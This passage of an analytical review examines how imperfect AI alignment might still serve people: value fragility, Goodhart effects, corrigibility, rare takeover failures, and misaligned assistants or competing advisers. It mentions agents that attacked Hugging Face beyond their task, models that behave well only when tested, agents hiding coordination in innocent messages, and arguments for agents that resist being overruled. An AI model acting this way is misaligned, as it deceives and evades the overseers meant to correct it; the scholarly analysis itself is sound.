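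People could also limit the AI's abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy, and finds that a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, however little of this information people can give, some proxy leaves them better off than at present if they constrain the agent's abilities enough. This result is called Goldilocks' Law. For the town that starts with 20 hectares of housing, an AI that could convert only 30 hectares would be ideal, even if nobody monitored the AI. The result proves that suitable limits exist, but developers would still have to find them and resist building something more capable.

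### What kind of error does training make?

So far it seems that leaving out a value can be ruinous, but giving one the wrong weight usually isn't. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that people who call human values fragile confuse these two kinds of error. Removing boredom from a set of values is a large change, she writes, so we can learn little from it about small ones. She compares the fragility argument to calling human faces fragile because a face looks wrong without a nose. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a programmer listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but machine learning systems learn from examples. Image models trained on photographs very rarely produce a face without a nose, and Grace expects a system trained on enough examples of human values to learn them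 about as accurately.

Grace also doubts that the range of acceptable values is as narrow as Yudkowsky suggests. People's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so human values themselves span a range. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting some other person decide it. Grace says she cannot describe values that are close enough to human ones to result from good training but would still be disastrous. Slightly overvaluing satisfaction relative to joy, for example, does not seem disastrous.

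Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the usual theoretical reasons for thinking that value is fragile also imply that one person's values, pursued to the limit, would be disastrous by the standards of another person with slightly different ones. He does not take this as a refutation of the fragility argument. Perhaps AI systems differ from people more than people differ from one another, or perhaps we should worry more about people too.

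The town's loss of 2% shows that Grace is right about wrong weights. Her evidence from faces is weaker, because an image model asked for a face produces a typical one, whereas a strong optimiser looks for an extreme. Carlsmith draws the same distinction when he says that a system must understand cats better to produce the most cat-like image possible than to recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. Current image models produce sensible pictures when asked for a maximally cat-like image, but Carlsmith thinks a fairer test may be to search directly for the image that a cat classifier scores highest.

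An error that is small on average can still do harm if it is enormous in rare cases, because a wide enough search will almost certainly find those cases. Suppose an editor publishes whichever essay gets the highest mark out of 100 from a marking program. If no mark is wrong by more than 5 points, the winner's true quality is within 10 points of the best essay's, however many essays the editor receives. Now suppose the marks are exact, except that one essay in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the program award 1,000. The average error is only about a tenth of a point. With ten essays, the chance that any contains the phrase is about one in a thousand. With a million essays, about a hundred will contain it, and one of these will win, though it will probably be mediocre.

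This is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error and distinguishes several outcomes. In the benign case, the proxy gradually becomes less informative, but optimising it still maximises the goal. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome to how common extreme values are. If very good results are more common than very large errors, harder optimisation keeps helping. As very large errors become relatively more common, harder optimisation first becomes useless, as in the editor's case, and then harmful. It would harm the editor's results if the phrase were so long that it left no room for an argument.

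We therefore cannot infer from good average behaviour how a much stronger system would act on the same values. Yudkowsky's current view is closer to this than to his original example. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that present methods are too crude to produce such a small error. He expects an AI to get parts of human values roughly right in training, but he expects the outcomes that best satisfy its version of those values to be very different from what people hoped.

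### Refusing harm instead of sharing ends

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he denies that people need to build one. In terms he borrows from Yudkowsky, a *sovereign* AI has values so good that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but follows instructions and accepts correction, including shutdown. Only the sovereign AI must have exactly the right ends, and even those would not make it safe to control, since an AI with perfect long-term values would still have reason to take power to achieve them.

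On Carlsmith's account, a corrigible AI is safe mainly because it rejects certain actions. A person who refuses to lie checks whether what she is about to say is a lie and, if it is, doesn't say it. She is not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI could check whether each available action follows the instructions and discard those that do not. It could still plan for the long term when told to, without caring about the long term for its own sake.

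Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts differ in some odd cases. But people also apply the word "honest" a little differently from one another, and we do not conclude that our friends will deceive us whenever something unusual happens. The second AI is dangerous only if the concepts differ in a case where it could do serious harm, and if the difference leads it to do that harm rather than something merely strange.

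He also argues that a rule of this kind works like a filter. An honest person checks that what she says is honest enough and then chooses among the options on other grounds, without searching for the most extreme example of honesty. Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible would have no obvious reason to seize power, whereas power helps with almost any long-term goal.

Carlsmith acknowledges that filters also have weaknesses. If a rule blocks the best route to a goal, an AI that pursues the goal tenaciously may take the next best route that the rule does not cover. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of catching each harmful plan, independently of the others. With ten harmful plans available, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. With a thousand, it is practically certain that at least one will, and an AI that prefers whichever plan makes the most money may well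 choose one of those that got through. The same error rate in the filter therefore matters more when the AI has more harmful plans available.

The rule must also carry the right weight. If it carries too little, the AI will break it when enough is at stake. This may have happened with the agents that knew the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. If it carries too much, the AI may become too cautious about breaking the rule to be useful. Carlsmith would therefore also restrict the harmful options an AI has, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability that could help with alignment research. He considers it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human systems with strange motives will refuse power, and he wants people to use the help of earlier systems to avoid having to do so.

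He notes that nobody has made a good argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that an AI that learned slightly different rules but behaved identically in training would probably seize power. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that imperfect motives guarantee disaster, but it does not show that corrigibility is robust. His evidence for robustness is that current models usually behave well in new situations, which is weaker evidence about systems with many more opportunities to do harm.

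### Rare failures

A system can learn values well enough to pass every test and still be dangerous. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical robot that has learned to fold towels and do other tasks that are hard to specify. Each second, it has a one in 100,000,000 chance of deciding to take over the world. It would probably pass a year of safety tests and reach the market, but on average it would decide to take over after about three years.

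One such robot has a 73% chance of getting through a year without failing, but with a thousand in use, the first failure would come after about 28 hours on average. Even if one robot runs for a year without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 10 million per second, which is ten times the rate in the example.

Testing many robots at once would help with random failures. If none of them failed, a thousand robots could accumulate enough hours in three and a half days to show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in 100 million. But the more worrying failures may not be random. If a robot goes wrong only when it has a real opportunity to take control, and no safe test offers one, testing will not reveal the fault. Carlsmith, too, sees the step from safe situations to dangerous ones as one of the main difficulties.

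Not every such failure would be a disaster. If a towel-folding robot decided to take over the world, it would probably just stop folding towels. According to the forum post, approximate values can also be benign, for example in an AI that has not learned why people enjoy food. A more important case would be an AI that has missed some human values but accepts correction and handles its uncertainty about those values well.

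### Is alignment all or nothing?

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment need not be perfect for the future to go very well, and that skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they deny that a partly aligned AI would produce a partly good future. They also expect little from gradual improvement by trial and error, because the first AI powerful enough to be a point of no return will differ in many ways from the weaker ones that researchers could safely study.

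Carlsmith thinks their argument still often assumes that an AI's motives must be exactly right. He says the argument shows that these motives will not carry over perfectly to every situation, but it needs to show that they will fail catastrophically in the situations the AI actually meets.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating partial alignment as one quantity. "95% aligned" might mean that an AI gives housing 5% too much weight and parks 5% too little, in which case the town would lose about a thousandth of the value it could have had. It might also mean that the AI cares about only 19 of the 20 things that matter, which could be ruinous if the missing one is essential. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction between an AI that has some human values and an AI that has all of them but gives them little weight. They add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not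 be 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely now.

An error in an AI's values stays small if the AI still gives substantial weight to everything that matters and its mistakes remain small even in the most extreme outcomes it could bring about. Leaving out a good can also be tolerable if that good can't fall below some minimum level or people can do without it. Otherwise, the loss grows with the AI's power to act on its goal. So a system with flawed aims can be very useful while it is weak and become dangerous as it gets stronger, even if its aims don't change.

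If people cannot get the values right, they have to limit the AI's power or correct its goal in time. Correction works only if the AI allows it, and its goal may give it no reason to. In the town that starts with 20 hectares of housing, the planners need to stop the AI at 50 hectares, but an AI whose only goal is to build housing would build more by preventing them.

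## When an assistant with different preferences helps more than an aligned one

The AI that builds on every hectare is dangerous because it acts on its own goal. But many AI systems only make suggestions, which a person can ignore. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant with different preferences sometimes helps a person more than one that shares the person's preferences. Economists had already found reasons to choose a central banker or an adviser who disagrees with the people he serves.

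### Shortlists for a person who makes mistakes

In Song and colleagues' model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows a person the top few, and she picks one. She has a true order of preference but sometimes misjudges it, as people do when they choose a film and then don't enjoy it. The algorithm is aligned with her if it assigns every option the same value she does.

In their example, a driver named Alice chooses among three routes. She ranks them correctly nine times in ten. Otherwise she swaps the best and second-best, but she always recognises the worst. A map program can show her two of the three.

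| Routes Alice sees | How often she takes the best |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| Best and second-best | 90% |
| Best and worst | 100% |
| Second-best and worst | 0% |

An aligned program doesn't help Alice because it shows her two favourite routes, which are the two she confuses. A program that wrongly ranks the worst route second shows her the best and the worst, so she avoids the only mistake she makes. Not every disagreement helps, though. If the program picked two routes at random, Alice would take the best one only 63% of the time.

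The first theorem compares two algorithms that differ only in how they order one pair of options. One orders the pair as the person does, and the other reverses it. She does better with the reversed order if both options are worthless to her, but worse if one of them is her favourite. Reversing the pair puts the worse option on more shortlists in place of the better one. The worse option is easier to reject, so she becomes more likely to pick each of the other options that appear beside it. The only option she picks less often is the better one of the pair, which is why she does worse when that option is her favourite.

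The second theorem covers the case where only her favourite option has any value. The best algorithm ranks her favourite first and the other options in the reverse of her order. With five routes, numbered from her best to her worst, the best algorithm would rank them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, and the worst would rank them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Of the ten pairs of routes, the best algorithm disagrees with her about six and the worst about only four. How often an assistant agrees with her is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps.

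### When the disagreement hurts

Real options are rarely worthless, and people sometimes make worse mistakes than Alice's. Song and colleagues often represent such mistakes with the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by the same factor for each additional pair in the wrong order. Suppose the best of three routes saves 10 minutes and the worst saves none. A careful driver correctly orders two routes that are next to each other in the true ranking 90% of the time, and a careless driver does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, the careful driver orders the best and worst routes correctly 98% of the time, and the careless driver 66%. The table gives the average minutes saved with each shortlist.

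| Saving on second-best route | Careful: best and second | Careful: best and worst | Careless: best and second | Careless: best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 6.6 |

If the second-best route saves nothing, the misaligned shortlist helps both drivers, as the first theorem predicts. If it saves 5 minutes, the misaligned shortlist still helps the careful driver but hurts the careless one, who too often takes the worst route by mistake. If it saves 9 minutes, confusing the top two routes hardly matters, and both drivers do better with the aligned shortlist.

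Song and colleagues prove more general conditions of this kind. Misalignment hurts if the person is very error-prone or if the algorithm misplaces options that are nearly as good as her favourite. It helps if the person is reasonably accurate, the two options that the algorithm reverses differ enough in value for her to tell them apart, and some other option is far more valuable than both. The reversed options can have some value themselves. In one example, four options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, and the person gains when the algorithm reverses the second and third.

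One algorithm usually serves many people, whose preferences differ from each other's and from the algorithm's. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the algorithm that maximises total benefit will follow the majority, and the minority may do worse than they would without it. Song and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves *uplift* if every type of user does better with it than without it. This is easy when each user values only one option and the algorithm's shortlist can include everyone's favourite while still leaving something out. In other cases a little randomness helps, because occasionally showing an option greatly benefits the few who want it, and the others can usually ignore it.

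They also simulated a restaurant that offers three of five kinds of sushi, using about 5,000 real rankings with artificial errors added. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, making the simulated diners more accurate reduced the share who gained from a fixed menu, because people who know what they want have less to gain from someone else's selection. The model has only one algorithm, so it doesn't cover competition for users among several misaligned systems.

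### What an aligned assistant would do

Suppose a friend of Alice's wants her to get home quickly and knows which routes she mixes up. If he had to show her two routes, he would choose the best and the worst. If he could show her only one, he would show her the best. He is intent-aligned with Alice because he is trying to do what she wants, and he may also share all her preferences. The aligned program does worse than this friend because it always lists the top two routes, regardless of what she will do with the list. The theorems therefore show a problem with copying a person's ranking, but they give her no reason to prefer an assistant that isn't trying to serve her.

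A defender of misalignment could reply that real assistants often lack information about their users' mistakes, so a program that happened to rank the routes differently could help by luck. But Alice or the program's designer would need to know about her mistakes to choose that program over the others, and a designer who knew about them could build that knowledge into an aligned program.

Song and colleagues suggest that users might sometimes do well to reduce personalisation, for example by deleting cookies. This advice goes further than their theorems support. The helpful algorithm must be able to identify Alice's favourite, and deleting her history may remove the information it needs to do so.

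The same technique can serve someone other than Alice. A company that collects a toll on the second-best route can show her only that route and the worst one. She will take the toll road every time and feel that she chose it. The more easily an assistant can steer her by choosing her shortlist, the more its goals matter.

### Orders and what people mean by them

Instructions can also misrepresent what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot an order at each step. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, but it has to infer them from her orders. It can obey an order or take the action it estimates she would prefer.

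Milli and colleagues define a robot's *autonomy advantage* as how much more value it achieves on average than it would by following a person's orders. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero. They prove that a robot that acts on the best possible estimate of her preferences never has a negative advantage, and that it should obey every order only if she always gives the best one. Robots that use other estimates also approach the largest possible advantage as they learn her true preferences, and they end up obeying only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, she eventually gains more, but the robot learns more slowly because her orders are worse evidence of her preferences.

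Suppose a woman wants tea every morning except after a bad night, when she wants coffee. One night in twenty is bad, and she presses the wrong button one time in ten. A machine that makes whichever drink she selects is right 90% of the time, while one that always makes tea is right 95% of the time. Now suppose she has a baby and every second night is bad. The first machine is still right 90% of the time, but the one that always makes tea is right only half the time.

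Milli and colleagues find the same danger in their simulations. A robot that leaves out some of the things a person cares about obeys too rarely and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot that also considers irrelevant things is too obedient at first, but it still gains in the end. They therefore recommend giving robots too many considerations rather than too few. They also propose a way to detect missing considerations. The robot obeys its first few orders. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to follow the order. If they often would not, its model of the person is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the long run they want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now to err on the side of obedience.

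This argument justifies some disobedience, such as a guide dog's refusal to lead its owner into traffic, but it doesn't justify an assistant having different aims. The robot disobeys because it is trying to do what the human wants. The only imperfect alignment in the model is the robot's incomplete knowledge of the human's preferences, and that makes the results worse.

### A banker who dislikes inflation

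Rogoff (1985) makes an economic case for choosing someone with different aims. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* argues that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than the public does.

He wants to solve a problem with central bankers' promises to keep inflation low. A central bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed their wages. A banker who shares the public's wish for more jobs will be tempted to do this even after promising not to. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises and employment is no higher on average.

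A simple version shows the size of the effect. Suppose, in percentage points,

employment = inflation − expected inflation − shock

public's loss = inflation² + (employment − 4)²

where employment is measured from its normal level, the public would like it to be 4 points higher, and shocks of +5 and −5 are equally likely. If workers expected no inflation, a banker with the public's preferences would create 2% on average to raise employment. They know this, so expected inflation rises until it reaches 4%, where he no longer gains by exceeding it. A banker who gives inflation three times as much weight stops at 1.3%.

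| Banker | Average inflation | Fall in employment after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's preferences | 4% | 2.5 | 44.5 |
| Gives inflation three times the weight | 1.3% | 3.75 | 33.4 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 5 | 41.0 |
| Shares the public's weights but must aim for −4% inflation | 0% | 2.5 | 28.5 |

Rogoff points out that the stricter banker does less to protect jobs after a shock, so his ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. A small increase above the public's own weight lowers average inflation. It does little harm after a shock because it moves only slightly away from the public's preferred balance between inflation and jobs.

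The objection to the shortlist theorems doesn't work here. A banker who tries at every moment to do what the public wants serves them worse than the stricter banker does, and being more intelligent wouldn't help him, because the problem is what others expect him to do. But the public could change his instructions instead of his preferences. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that a banker with a suitably low inflation target does better than Rogoff's banker if changes in employment don't persist from one period to the next. The last row of the table uses this method. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reply that a stricter banker can still be worth having when the pressure towards inflation varies at random and instructions can't cover every case.

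Both methods work only if the public can't easily overrule the banker. Once wages are fixed, people would like a little extra inflation, and if they could order it, workers would again expect it. Rogoff's argument therefore favours an agent that resists some of its principals' later wishes. Carlsmith wants AI systems that accept correction, so a developer who applied Rogoff's method to AI would give up some ability to correct it in return for more credible promises.

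### An adviser who wants to prove a point

An adviser who disagrees may also work harder. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who looks for evidence before someone else makes a decision. The two want the same result but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser alone bears the burden of the search, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it.

Suppose a council must choose the height of a flood wall. It expects floods of 2 metres, while its adviser expects 4 metres. Both want the wall to match the floods, and both count the harm from an error as its square. If new evidence gets half the weight in their beliefs, then seeing it narrows their disagreement from 2 metres to 1. If the council is sure to see whatever he finds, the adviser's gain from finding evidence is

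gain = reduction in uncertainty + (2² − 1²)

An adviser who agreed with the council would gain only the first term. The other 3 units come from the adviser's belief that the evidence will show he is right and bring the council's decision closer to his view. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

The adviser has a second motive to search if he can keep his findings to himself. The council knows he might hide evidence that floods will be somewhat lower than it expects. If he reports nothing, it will suspect him of this and build a lower wall. He doesn't want that, so he searches harder for something to report.

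Che and Kartik prove that a decision-maker is better off with some difference of opinion between her and her adviser than with none. When the difference is small, the adviser hides very little, and the adviser's extra effort is worth more than the lost information. If the amount of effort were fixed, an adviser with the same opinion would be best. A small difference in preferences, rather than beliefs, need not help, because an adviser who only wants a higher wall has no reason to expect that the evidence will support one. In one numerical example, the decision-maker did worse at first as the adviser's preferences moved away from hers, and she did better than with an adviser who shared her preferences only when the difference was large.

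The argument therefore supports an adviser with a different opinion, not one with different values. It also depends on a separate misalignment, because the adviser cares about his own effort as well as the decision. If he didn't mind the effort of searching, he would search as hard as he could whatever his opinion, and the council would do best with an adviser who agreed with it and so had no reason to hide anything. It is unclear whether an AI has anything like this aversion to effort. Some of OpenAI's earlier models tended to stop short on difficult work, but it doesn't follow that a wish to win an argument would have kept them going.

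Machine learning offers a closer parallel. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often train the network to treat it as 99 times as bad. Training the network without this weighting and adjusting its predictions afterwards gave better results in every run and at every stage of training, judged by the doctors' own measure of how bad each error is. The same pattern appeared in a test on ordinary images.

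They explain this by separating learning about a scan from choosing what to report. With the weighting, a network that estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia should report about 96%, and one that estimates 60% should report about 99%. Because these reports are so close, the network gains little in training from learning to tell such patients apart. Without the weighting it learns more, and a hospital can then follow up every scan with a chance above 1%, which is the right threshold when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The result survives the objection in a limited form, since training on a different goal can help, but only because someone restores the right goal before the system is used.

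### When the AI makes the decision

Several of these advantages disappear when no person makes the final choice. If the map program drives the car, it has to pick one route, and being wrong about the other two no longer protects Alice from her own mistakes. Disagreement about the best route is as harmful as before. Che and Kartik similarly prove that if the adviser makes the decision himself, the best adviser is one who shares the decision-maker's opinion, because he no longer has anyone to persuade and would interpret the evidence in his own way. The decision-maker does better still by keeping the decision and choosing an adviser who disagrees slightly.

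The robot in Milli and colleagues' model acts by itself but shares the human's preferences, so of these agents, only Rogoff's banker both acts alone and benefits people by having different preferences from theirs.

An AI could help in a similar way in a negotiation. Suppose a woman is selling her car and would take £8,000 rather than lose the sale. A buyer who knows this will offer £8,000. If she hands the sale to an AI that would rather lose the sale than accept less than £9,000, a buyer who values the car at £10,000 will pay £9,000. As with the banker, the buyer has to know the AI's preferences and believe that she won't overrule it. The arrangement also has a drawback like the one Rogoff describes, since she will lose the sale if the buyer values the car at £8,500, even though a price between £8,000 and £8,500 would have suited them both.

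In both cases someone chooses the agent's preferences to solve a known problem. The public wants a banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but only to a limited degree, and gives him control of one area of policy. A fault left over from training may change an AI's preferences in any direction and affect everything it does. To use Rogoff's method safely, developers would need to measure how an AI's preferences differ from its user's and set the difference precisely. Developers who could do that would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

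## Whether several misaligned systems can together serve people well

Rogoff's method needs an agent whose preferences differ from the public's by the right amount. People who cannot set a system's preferences that precisely might instead use several systems with different faults. Similarly, in court, neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer wants quite what the judge wants, but she learns more from hearing both than from hearing only one.

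*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that misaligned advisers who compete can serve a person about as well as one aligned adviser if their biases roughly cancel. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that perfect alignment is impossible, and that people should therefore encourage a variety of AI agents that have different aims and keep one another in check. The advisers in the first paper can only talk, but the agents in the second might also act, and having several rival systems protects people much better from bad advice than from harmful acts.

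### Biases that cancel

In an example from Collina and colleagues, a doctor consults AI advisers made or sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser's objective includes both patients' recovery and prescriptions of its own company's drug. Suppose three companies have one drug each, and each adviser adds 6 points to the value of its company's drug.

| Drug prescribed | Benefit to patient | Value to adviser A | Value to adviser B | Value to adviser C | Advisers' average |
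|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Drug A is best for this patient. Although advisers B and C each prefer a different drug, the average of their scores is always 2 points above the patient's benefit, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

Collina and colleagues call this condition *market alignment*. It holds if

weighted average of the advisers' values + a constant = the user's value, to within ε

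for every option and every state of the world, where values run from 0 to 1 and no weight is negative. The user does not have to know the weights, and no single adviser has to resemble her. A new adviser can only make the condition easier to meet, because its weight can always be zero.

### Why rivals tell the truth

The doctor still has to find out which drug is best, and the advisers may try to mislead her. In the model, each company first commits to a rule for how its adviser will converse, much as a developer does when it releases a trained model. The doctor knows these rules, questions all the advisers, and then prescribes. Each company cares what she prescribes, regardless of which adviser persuaded her. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, where no company could do better by changing only its own rule.

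Their simplest theorem assumes that an aligned adviser could have shown the doctor the best choice. Under that assumption, she does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than she would have done with that adviser. If the companies have settled on rules that withhold some information from her, any one of them could switch to telling her everything, and she would then choose the best drug whichever company had switched. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching, so the switch would not raise the average of their values. That average is within ε of the doctor's own value, so learning everything could raise her value by at most 2ε.

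This works only if the advisers take account of one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and a judge gets 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 points if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one, and none for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 points if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one, and none for a conviction. The two lawyers' points always add up to the judge's.

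If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no further evidence will convict everyone. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half the guilty, which is just credible enough to win acquittals. The judge averages 5/3 points, the same as if she had convicted everyone without a hearing. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would expose the guilty defendants the defence vouched for, and the judge would get every verdict right. So a person who asks several chatbots the same question may not get this benefit, because their makers may not have designed them with one another in mind.

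Another theorem covers users who can learn only roughly how good each option is. The user must honestly report her current estimates in each round of conversation. She must also choose with some randomness, favoring better options, so that a small error in her estimates can't completely change her choice. The guarantee also requires her information to overlap with the advisers'. It can fail if each side's information is useless without the other's, like two halves of the combination to a safe.

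The last theorem makes no assumption about what the user can learn. She tries out all the advisers, picks the one that would benefit her most on average, and uses only that one. In equilibrium she again does about as well as with an aligned adviser. A company whose adviser she rejects can win her over by offering a better one, and it will want to whenever it also prefers the choices she would then make. But the trial has to be accurate, and a model that can detect testing might behave well in the trial and differently in use.

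Collina and colleagues also simulated this contest in games with up to six advisers, small enough for a computer to solve completely. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and she usually did better. In most cases, adding a second adviser helped her significantly. They acknowledge that equilibria in real situations may be too hard to compute, and that the model assumes the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears.

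### Whether real models meet the condition

Biases might cancel by accident. If every developer aims at the user's values and misses in a random direction, the average of many attempts will be close to the target. Collina and colleagues prove that this works if the number of independently trained models is greater than

ln(2 × options × states / probability of failure) / (2ε²)

With ten options, ten states of the world and a 5% chance of failure, an ε of 0.05 requires about 1,660 models. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies train the leading systems. More models help only if their errors are independent. Averaging the readings of a hundred thermometers mostly cancels out their individual errors, but not an error they all share, such as a factory setting that is one degree too high.

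Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets, including ETHICS and MovieLens. They used 1,000 short moral scenarios from ETHICS. A language model instructed to judge like an ordinary person stood in for the user, and the same model given 100 rewordings of those instructions provided the advisers. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was each film's average rating from real people, and the advisers again came from 100 variations on one set of instructions. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the weighted combination of advisers that came closest to the target, then checked it on examples they had not used to choose the weights.

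| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in squared error compared with the best single adviser | 52% | 75% |
| The same, if the weights must add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Advisers out of 100 that received any weight | about 18 | about 26 |

A 75% cut in squared error halves the typical error, and a 52% cut reduces it by about 30%. The results were similar when the advisers had very different instructions, such as judging as a utilitarian or as a lawyer, or rating films as a fan of action or of romance.

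The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from Americans and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people from each of several surveys, the researchers looked for the combination of models that best matched each person's opinions. This combination consistently matched them more closely than the best single model did. This is the most realistic of the tests, because it used separate models and the opinions of individual people.

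The tests show that a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model can. They do not show that the match is good enough for the theorems, because the theorems limit the largest error that could affect the outcome and the tests measured average error. The average can be small even when the error in a rare case is enormous, as with the editor's marking program. If the advisers' errors were random and cancelled out, a simple average of 100 advisers should have been very accurate on the film ratings, but it did worse than the best single adviser. The advisers probably shared some errors, which only carefully chosen weights could correct.

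### A bias that all the advisers share

The doctor's advisers also share a bias, which favors drugs over rest. The average of their scores is 2 points too high for every drug, but not for rest. Their biases cancel when she chooses between drugs, but some patients need no drug at all, and the shared bias could lead her to prescribe one anyway.

Suppose that for some patients rest is worth 6 points and each drug is worth 5. If the doctor knows this, she prescribes rest, and each adviser gets 6. If she believes that these patients need a drug and prescribes each of the three equally often, each adviser gets 11 points a third of the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 7. All three advisers do better if she never learns that rest is best, so competition gives none of them a reason to tell her. The theorem still holds, but ε is now 1 point, so it guarantees only that she loses no more than 2 points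 per patient.

One adviser with the opposite bias could remove this bias, though ten more drug companies would not. Suppose an insurer provides a fourth adviser, which subtracts 6 points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. The average of the four then equals the patient's benefit for every option, including rest. The insurer's adviser is as misaligned as the others, since it would deny some patients drugs they need, but it has a reason to reveal when rest is best.

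AI companies may share a bias of this kind. They tend to earn more when people use AI more, so none gains much from a chatbot that tells a lonely user to switch it off and ring a friend. An adviser from a health service or a charity might do more to correct this bias than another commercial chatbot.

Collusion is less of a threat when the advisers' biases cancel out. If a conspiracy made every adviser better off, their average payoff would rise, and so would the doctor's. A conspiracy that harms her must also harm at least one adviser whose payoff counts toward the average, and that adviser can end it by telling her the truth. This protection disappears if the others can punish that adviser for speaking or reward it for staying silent, possibilities the model leaves out. If the advisers share a bias, they don't need to collude, because each already prefers to stay silent.

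Großmann describes two studies of whether AI agents collude. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel, without telling them to collude. Some agents began to pursue conflicting goals, and the group did worse, though talk of collusion did not always lead to action. Motwani and colleagues found that agents can hide their coordination in innocent-looking messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated, but they all came from one developer, and we expect rivals with opposed aims to find it harder to cooperate.

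### The argument that perfect alignment is impossible

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues arrive at competition by another route. They begin with the mathematics of what computers can and cannot work out, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. By results of Gödel and Turing, no general method can predict everything that such a system will do.
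3. Any system that people build to control it has the same limitation.
4. So nobody can guarantee that a generally intelligent system is fully aligned.
5. People should therefore manage misalignment by maintaining many agents with different aims, so that none can dominate.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes the researchers' goal as a diverse ecosystem of AI systems that can balance and correct one another. They call this diversity "agentic neurodivergence".

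Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But a program that only prints the numbers from 1 to 100 will clearly stop. Similarly, we can sometimes establish facts about a particular AI system even without a general test for alignment. Suppose an AI controls a building's heating through a valve that physically cannot let the temperature rise above 25 degrees. Nobody can predict everything the AI will compute, but we know it will not overheat the building. Großmann, who is also pessimistic about guarantees, accepts that impossibility results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

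The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible system and situation. A system can still be aligned even if nobody can prove it, and an engineer might have strong evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular job. People also do not need perfect alignment if something like Minai's bounded alignment is enough.

If the argument ruled out adequate alignment, it would also undermine the proposed remedy. A group of computers that exchange messages is itself a computer, so people could not predict everything the group would do either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that nobody can prove whether the agents would eventually converge on the same behaviour. The case for competing agents therefore depends on evidence that they restrain one another.

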